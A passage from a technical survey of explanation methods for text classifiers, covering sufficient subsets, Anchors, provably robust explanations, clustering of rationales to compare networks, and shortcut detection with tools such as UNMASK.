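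An *optimal robust explanation* is the set with the lowest total cost that fixes the prediction under the allowed replacements. If every word costs the same, it is the set with the fewest words. The main algorithm, which extends one from Ignatiev and colleagues, learns from its failures:

1. Propose a set of words to fix, starting with none.
2. Run a verifier, a program that either proves that no allowed replacement changes the prediction or returns one that does.
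3. If it returns a replacement text, record which words differ from the original. Any valid explanation must fix at least one of them.
4. Propose the smallest set that contains at least one word from every recorded group, and return to step 2.

For *very good film*, the verifier might first return *not good film*, so the algorithm records the changed word, {*very*}. It then proposes {*very*}, and the verifier returns *very dull movie*, which adds the group {*good*, *film*}. If the algorithm next proposes {*very*, *film*}, the verifier returns *very dull film*, which adds {*good*}. The algorithm then proposes {*very*, *good*}, which passes. This set must be a smallest explanation, because every valid explanation contains a word from each recorded group and no smaller set does.

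Groups with few words are the most informative because they leave few choices. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a quick random search for the fewest word replacements that change the prediction. For the input "this one is baaaaad movie!", the new version took 79 seconds, whereas the original algorithm had no answer after two hours.

Their second algorithm searches for the largest set of words that can all vary freely and returns the remaining words. It was faster than the first algorithm on the same input, taking 0.79 seconds, but slower on a tweet, taking 931 seconds compared with 159.

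The experiments covered film-review sentences (SST), tweets and longer film reviews (IMDB), with 40 texts from each. The SST and tweet texts had 10 to 50 words, and the IMDB texts had 25 to 100. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, with three to six layers and between 1,300 and 18,000 parameters. Each word had an embedding of only five numbers. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.89.

For ε-balls, the explanation lengths and run times were:

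| ε | Length in words | Seconds, first algorithm | Seconds, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 64 ± 64 | 8 ± 8 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 340 ± 335 | 176 ± 176 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 3,563 ± 3,536 | 2,540 ± 2,539 |

The spreads are about as large as the times themselves, so some texts took seconds and others much longer. A tenfold increase in ε made the second algorithm about 300 times slower.

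#### How anchors fare under every replacement

La Malfa and colleagues also checked whether keeping an anchor's words fixed would preserve the prediction for every replacement in a box, with k = 15 for the fully connected networks and k = 25 for the convolutional ones.

| Network and data | Average precision | Anchors that fix the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
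| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

A precision of 0.996 doesn't rule out exceptions. The comparison holds Anchors to a strict standard, though, because a single point in the box where the prediction changes counts as a failure, even if that point corresponds to no word. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors doesn't guarantee the prediction throughout the box. Their algorithm can repair an anchor by keeping its words and adding the fewest others needed to keep the prediction from changing.

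The method can also test whether a decision depends on words that shouldn't matter, such as names. Because of monotonicity, this takes only one check, which holds all the other words fixed and lets the names vary. If some replacement of the names changes the prediction, every explanation must include at least one name. This happened with a review that began "Austin Powers in Goldmember", when each name could vary within a box around its 27 nearest words. In another review, the box was built from 375 neighbours. A box that large may include strongly negative words, so a changed prediction there is weaker evidence that the network relies on the names.

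### Training a network to return a subset

BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, roughly 6,000 times as many as the biggest network in those experiments. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues worked with a model of that size, but without proving that the subsets hold whatever the other words are. Their network marks a subset as it makes its prediction, and it can be trained with either mask tokens or random words in place of the unmarked words. A third version uses an *adversarial attack*, a search for the small changes that most disrupt the prediction, but they tried it only on images.

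They tested the other two versions on film reviews and on SNLI sentence pairs. The table gives the average subset size and the share of subsets that keep the label, both in per cent.

| Method | Reviews: size | Label kept, masks | Label kept, random words | SNLI: size | Label kept, masks | Label kept, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 10 | 40.2 | 35.2 |
| SIS | 22.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
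| Trained with masks | 29.0 | 98.1 | – | 39 | 95.9 | – |
| Trained with random words | 49.7 | – | 95.7 | 53.7 | – | 95.4 |

Anchors kept the label for 89.1% of reviews when the other words were replaced with random words but only 39.6% when they were masked, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other. The trained networks did well with the type of replacement used in their training, but they marked more of the text. Subsets that had to keep the label with random words took up about half of the text, which is long for a rationale, although training with a heavier penalty on size could shorten them.

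Anchors averaged 22 seconds per review and exceeded a ten-minute limit on a fifth of them. The trained networks were far faster, and their accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But training takes about twice as much computation, and a high average doesn't guarantee that any particular subset will hold. Training against attacks doesn't prove this either. On ImageNet photographs, 19% of the subsets from the attack-trained network failed when Bassan and colleagues attacked the remaining pixels.

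### Progress on other kinds of data

Proofs have also become practical for larger networks, but the 2026 work on them covers images and tables, not text. Some of the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018 had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. By 2022, Wu and colleagues could explain convolutional networks for traffic signs, taking 854 seconds per image.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees several pixels at once instead of testing them one at a time. This is risky because two pixels may each be irrelevant alone but matter together. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the network's safety margin, valid even when the other pixels vary too. It frees pixels as long as their limits add up to no more than the margin. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and four pixels have limits of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three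 limits add up to 0.9, so FAME can free those pixels together and only the fourth stays fixed.

For a convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME fixed an average of 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds, while VERIX+, an improved version of VERIX, fixed 338 and took 185 seconds. For a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME was also faster, but it fixed more pixels (333 compared with 313). FAME's limits are cautious, so it sometimes fixes pixels that could safely vary. The largest network tested was ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs. Boumazouza and colleagues say the approach can handle discrete inputs, but they ran no text experiments.

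Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, can find the smallest explanation quickly because they restrict the kind of network. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n).

The damage from each feature is now independent of the others, so one can rank the features by the most damage each could do. A binary search then finds how many of the most damaging ones must stay fixed. The number of checks on the full model grows only logarithmically with n.

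They tested three tabular datasets. On breast-cancer data, the smallest explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to find, while the one-pass method returned more than 16 features and took over ten minutes. On credit data from FICO, the new method took 318 seconds, compared with 146 or 250 for the old one, depending on the order of deletion, but its explanations were shorter. When they replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the other guaranteed the prediction.

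They didn't run tests on text, and the additive form suits it poorly, because if each word adds its own amount regardless of its neighbours, *not* can't reverse the meaning of *good*. They also acknowledge that verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

When proofs are infeasible, sampling is still an option. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) explains classifiers of *point clouds*, sets of points that describe the surface of an object. It divides each object into regions, and a solver proposes which ones to keep. It then repeatedly replaces the other regions at random with pieces of other objects and checks whether the prediction stays the same often enough. If it doesn't, the solver rules out that set of regions and all its subsets.

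Ruling out the subsets is safe only if the condition is monotone, which Xing and Lagniez assume. High-probability sufficiency needn't be monotone, as in the *good slow funny* example, so the method could discard a smaller set that would have passed. On the ModelNet40 objects, MiSS had an average precision of 90% with PointNet and 87% with PointMLP, two standard networks for point clouds, compared with 83% and 59% for Anchors. MiSS took 20 seconds per object with PointNet and 39 with PointMLP. Xing and Lagniez also tested it with logistic regression on tabular data, but not on text. MiSS uses only the model's predictions, so it could in principle run on a language model, with sentences as the regions.

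### Choosing a condition

For a large text classifier already in use, it is realistic to search for replacement words that change the decision. One can take an SIS and fill the masked positions with sampled words, then with words chosen to change the decision, such as *not*, *never* and opposites of the original words. If any replacement changes the decision, the subset doesn't guarantee it. If 300 random texts all keep the decision, probably fewer than 1% of replacements sampled the same way would change it, but rare exceptions may remain.

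A proof is worth the computation when a single exception would be serious and a small network can perform the task. The user then needs to choose the allowed replacements as carefully as the mask for an SIS, because the proof covers only those replacements.

| Method | Condition | Guarantee | Cost | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Decision stands with the other words masked | Holds for that mask, and no single word can go | p(p + 1)/2 scores for the first subset | Median 3.9% of a beer review (LSTM), average 22.6% of a film review (BERT) |
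| Anchors | Decision stands under most random replacements | Statistical, so rare exceptions are possible | Many sampled texts for each candidate | 1.1% of a film review, 10% of an SNLI pair (BERT) |
| Probabilistic sufficient explanation | Same, with words drawn from a model of the data | Depends on the data model | Sampling or calculation, plus building the data model | Varies with the data model and required precision |
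| Abductive explanation | Decision stands under every allowed replacement | Proof, and subset-minimal after one pass | One proof per word, each possibly very slow | Often the whole text if replacements are unlimited |
| Optimal robust explanation | Decision stands under every replacement near the original words | Proof, and the fewest words possible | From under a second to hours on networks of up to 18,000 parameters | About 5 to 7.5 words with ε-balls |
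| Network trained to mark subsets | Training favours short subsets that keep the label | None for an individual text | Twice the training, then about a millisecond per text | 29% to 54% of the text (BERT) |

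## Using rationales from many texts to study or compare classifiers

A single SIS explains one decision. To study how a classifier behaves in general, one can collect the subsets from all the texts that received the same decision and look for recurring patterns. Carter and colleagues did this with the strongly positive and strongly negative predictions in a test set of 7,000 beer reviews.

### Grouping similar subsets

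They measured how much two subsets differ with the *Jaccard distance*, which is the share of their combined words that they don't have in common:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, {*grapefruit*, *mango*, *pineapple*} and {*mango*, *pineapple*, *incredible*} contain four different words in total and share two, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Identical sets are at distance 0, and sets with no word in common are at distance 1.

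They then grouped the subsets with DBSCAN. This algorithm starts a cluster from any subset that has at least a chosen number of others within a chosen distance. It adds those neighbours to the cluster, continues from each one that also has enough close neighbours, and leaves isolated subsets out.

Jaccard distance ignores word order, so the distance between *good, not bad* and *bad, not good* is 0. DBSCAN can also put two subsets with no words in common into the same cluster. For example, {*great*} and {*amazing*} are at distance 1, but {*great*, *amazing*} is at distance 0.5 from each and can link them if DBSCAN's distance threshold is at least 0.5. A cluster may therefore be a chain of overlapping subsets rather than variations on one idea.

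### What the clusters contained

The LSTM's subsets formed seven clusters for positive aroma and six for negative. The table gives examples from eight of these clusters, with the number of times each subset occurred.

| Prediction | Examples from one cluster |
|---|---|
| Positive | *smell amazing wonderful* (2), *amazing amazing* (2) |
| Positive | *grapefruit mango pineapple* (2), *mango pineapple incredible* (1) |
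| Positive | *creme brulee brulee* (3), *incredible creme brulee* (1) |
| Positive | *dose oak chocolate vanilla acidic* (1), *vanilla figs oak thinner great* (1) |
| Negative | *awful* (15), *skunky skunky* (9), *skunky t* (7) |
| Negative | *vomit* (16) |
| Negative | *garbage* (3), *taste garbage* (1) |
| Negative | *rice t rice* (2), *budweiser rice* (1) |

Most of the positive subsets occurred only once or twice, so someone reading them one at a time would not have noticed that fruit or dessert words recurred. The most common positive subsets all had at least two words, while *awful* or *vomit* alone was enough for a negative prediction.

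The last cluster is the most suspicious. *Rice* is an ingredient of some mass-market lagers, not a smell, and *t* is probably a reviewer's heading for taste. The LSTM may be predicting a bad smell from the type of beer. That prediction may often be right, but it would be wrong for a rice lager with a good aroma.

Biologists already know many of the DNA patterns that a classifier should use. Carter and colleagues compared their SISs with *motifs*, the short sequences to which particular proteins bind. For one protein, the SISs formed two clusters, and both aligned with the known motif. Across all 422 datasets, the SISs were significantly closer to the known motifs than the rationales from other methods were. Beer reviews have no such reference, so interpreting their clusters requires judgement.

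### Comparing an LSTM with a convolutional network

Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network (CNN) on the beer reviews. It slides 128 filters along the review, three words at a time, and keeps only the strongest response from each filter. Its mean squared error on the test reviews was 0.026, compared with 0.025 for the LSTM, so the two networks are almost equally accurate.

They pooled the subsets from both networks, clustered them again and calculated what share of each cluster came from the LSTM.

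| Prediction | Most common subsets in the cluster | Share from the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | *great* (248), *amazing* (119), *wonderful* (112) | 21% |
| Positive | *delicious* (56) | 0% |
| Positive | *very nice* (23) | 0% |
| Positive | *brulee* (14), *creme brulee brulee* (3) | 40% |
| Positive | *best smelling* (23), *pineapple mango* (6) | 47% |
| Positive | *complex aroma* (5), *aroma complex peaches complex* (1) | 70% |
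| Negative | *not* (247), *no* (105), *bad* (104) | 29% |
| Negative | *faint* (82) | 0% |
| Negative | *vomit* (26) | 62% |

The CNN relied more on short, general praise, while the LSTM more often needed combinations such as *complex aroma*. This fits the CNN's design, since each of its filters covers only three words. Carter and colleagues conclude that the CNN is worse at telling praise for the aroma from praise for the taste or appearance. All 56 cases of *delicious* came from the CNN, which is good evidence for their conclusion.

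The percentages are harder to interpret without knowing what share of all the subsets came from the LSTM. If the LSTM supplied a quarter of them, 21% would be about average and 47% would be high. The CNN may well have supplied more subsets than the LSTM, because a one-word subset leaves more words in the review for the next search. The 70% for the *complex aroma* cluster probably describes only about ten subsets, since the cluster's four most common subsets occurred eight times in total.

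Carter and colleagues also compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, a CNN with 99.1% test accuracy and a fully connected network with 98.3%. For the digit 4, the CNN relied on connected strokes in a small part of the image, while the fully connected network used pixels from all over the digit. Carter and colleagues infer that the CNN would more easily mistake other characters with similar strokes for a 4. This would be easy to test with handwritten letters.

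### Whether subsets transfer to another model

Another way to compare two networks is to run one on the subsets found for the other. For the beer reviews, an SIS from either the LSTM or the CNN was usually insufficient for the other network. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the two networks base their positive predictions on different evidence.

The test probably exaggerates the difference between the two networks. FindSIS stops as soon as the score reaches τ, so an SIS may only just be sufficient for its own network. If it scores 0.86 with the LSTM and 0.83 with the CNN, it counts as a failure even though the two networks nearly agree. Also, the reviews had to score at least 0.85 only with the network that the SIS came from, so the other network may have scored some of them lower even on the full text. A fairer test would use only reviews that both networks rate above τ, and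 compare the second network's score on each SIS with its score on the same number of random words.

The image study by Carter and colleagues avoids the problem of near misses by measuring accuracy instead of comparing scores with a threshold. They used BackSelect to choose 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph for one ResNet18 network, then gave the same pixels to other networks.

| Network | Accuracy on the chosen pixels |
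|---|---|
| The ResNet18 used to choose them | 94.8% |
| Another ResNet18 | 25.8% |
| ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| VGG16 | 27.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the other networks could extract some information from the pixels, but not much. The second ResNet18 had the same design as the first but did no better than ResNet20 or VGG16, so random differences in training seem to matter at least as much as the design. This weakens the beer comparison, which used only one LSTM and one CNN. Training several of each would show which differences are due to the design.

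The low accuracies may also reflect how the networks handle masked images more than how they handle ordinary ones, an objection that Hase and colleagues raised for masked text. Two networks could use the same parts of a full photograph and still respond differently to a few scattered pixels.

An SIS explains a model rather than the task. The SIS {*delicious*} shows which word was enough for one CNN's prediction, but it doesn't show which words really go with a good aroma. Carter and colleagues call CIFAR-10 classification "highly underdetermined", meaning a network can do well by relying on any of many different patterns.

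Someone auditing a classifier in use therefore needs subsets from that exact classifier, and new ones each time it is retrained. Someone studying the task should train several networks from different starting weights and look for clusters that include subsets from all of them. Such a cluster is more likely to reflect the data, though it may reflect a flaw in the data, such as a habit of the people who wrote the labels.

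### Subsets from code models and embeddings

Li and colleagues' 2022 study of code models used SISs as training data instead of clustering them. In an example from one of their tasks, summarising code, the SIS left out the function and class names, which a programmer would probably look at first.

On eight standard language tasks, the general language model XLNet scored 3 to 5 points lower when trained on SISs than when trained with 15% of the text masked. With 80% masking, it scored higher than the SIS version on seven tasks and tied on the other. The SIS and 80% masking versions probably kept different amounts of text, which limits the comparison, but the results provide no evidence that the search picked out especially informative words. Li and colleagues state that an SIS for one model is rarely an SIS for another, but they give no figure.

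ShortKit-ML, which looks for sufficient subsets of an embedding's dimensions, assesses a whole dataset by averaging the subset sizes over up to 200 test samples. Its published benchmark data include embeddings of 2,000 chest X-rays, with 512 dimensions each. With the default limit of 15%, the tool would flag this dataset if the average subset had 76 dimensions or fewer.

A small average is weak evidence of a shortcut, since a few dimensions may carry the legitimate signal. The average can also be small because a logistic regression still predicts one of the two classes when every dimension is set to zero. For samples predicted to be in that class, the tool may be able to remove almost everything without changing the prediction.

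The tool has a more useful second measure for datasets that record a group for each sample, such as the patient's sex or race. It calculates what share of the dimensions in the sufficient subsets also differ between the groups. If 30% of all dimensions differ between men and women, we would expect an overlap of about 30% by chance, so that is no reason for concern, but 80% would be.

### Testing suspected shortcuts with UNMASK

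Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, begin with patterns in the dataset and then test whether the classifier uses them:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, and checks them again on separate examples.
3. A second language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a third checks the result.
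4. A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like SNLI, the first step produced 625 proposals and the second reduced them to ten. Rewriting confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows four of them. The odds ratio measures how strongly the pattern is associated with the label in the data, and 1 means no association. The changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

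| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability, points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| *There*, *was*, *is* or *are* in the first, *no* or *none* in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the first, *never*, *none* or *no* in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

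Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. The principle is right, but the row is a poor example, because its change of −7.4 points is larger than the −6.8 of a confirmed pattern. The last row's pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few examples for a significant result. The three patterns confirmed only for BERT are better evidence. Removing them changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points, with confidence intervals that included zero.

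On film reviews, the filter found words such as *excellent* and *stupid*, but rewriting confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. A rewritten review that is just as positive should get the same prediction. Similarly, a cluster of praise words is a fault in a classifier that is supposed to rate only the aroma, but not in a classifier of overall sentiment.

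The confirmed patterns can also help repair a classifier. Using online comments labelled for toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on data balanced by these patterns. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

### What a cluster suggests and how to confirm it

UNMASK can find patterns that SIS clustering would miss. One confirmed pattern on MNLI was a second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first. No set of words can express this, and masking keeps the text at its original length, so the pattern remains even when every word is masked. But UNMASK can test only patterns that a language model proposes and that fit in a line of code. SIS clusters come from the classifier's own scores, so they can reveal combinations that nobody thought to propose and are a good source of candidates for testing.

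A cluster alone doesn't show that the classifier relies on the cluster's words in full texts. To confirm this, researchers need to change those words in ordinary texts while keeping the rest as constant as possible.

UNMASK tests whether a prediction depends on a pattern by rewriting the text to remove it. Like any deletion test, this can miss evidence the classifier uses when the remaining text is enough for the same prediction. Rewriting also changes more than the intended pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns at once, so they treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what each one contributes.

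When a classifier uses simple features, one can remove the features themselves. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunal cases. To find candidates for removal experiments, the study used a language model, which flagged 200 of 5,000 three-word phrases, including "sought to amend", as likely to give the outcome away. The study also compares accuracy on cases with and without such giveaways to show how much the models gain from them.

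A more direct test of a sufficient subset is to put its words into other texts, which is one of the five checks on a rationale. To see whether the CNN uses *delicious* to predict aroma, one could take 100 reviews with middling aroma ratings and add "the taste is delicious" to one copy of each and "the taste is sweet" to another. The text about the aroma stays the same, so the predicted aroma should too. If the differences in predicted aroma between the copies have a standard deviation of 0.05, their average has a standard error of 0.005. An average prediction 0.02 higher with *delicious* would then be clear evidence that the CNN uses a word about taste to predict aroma.
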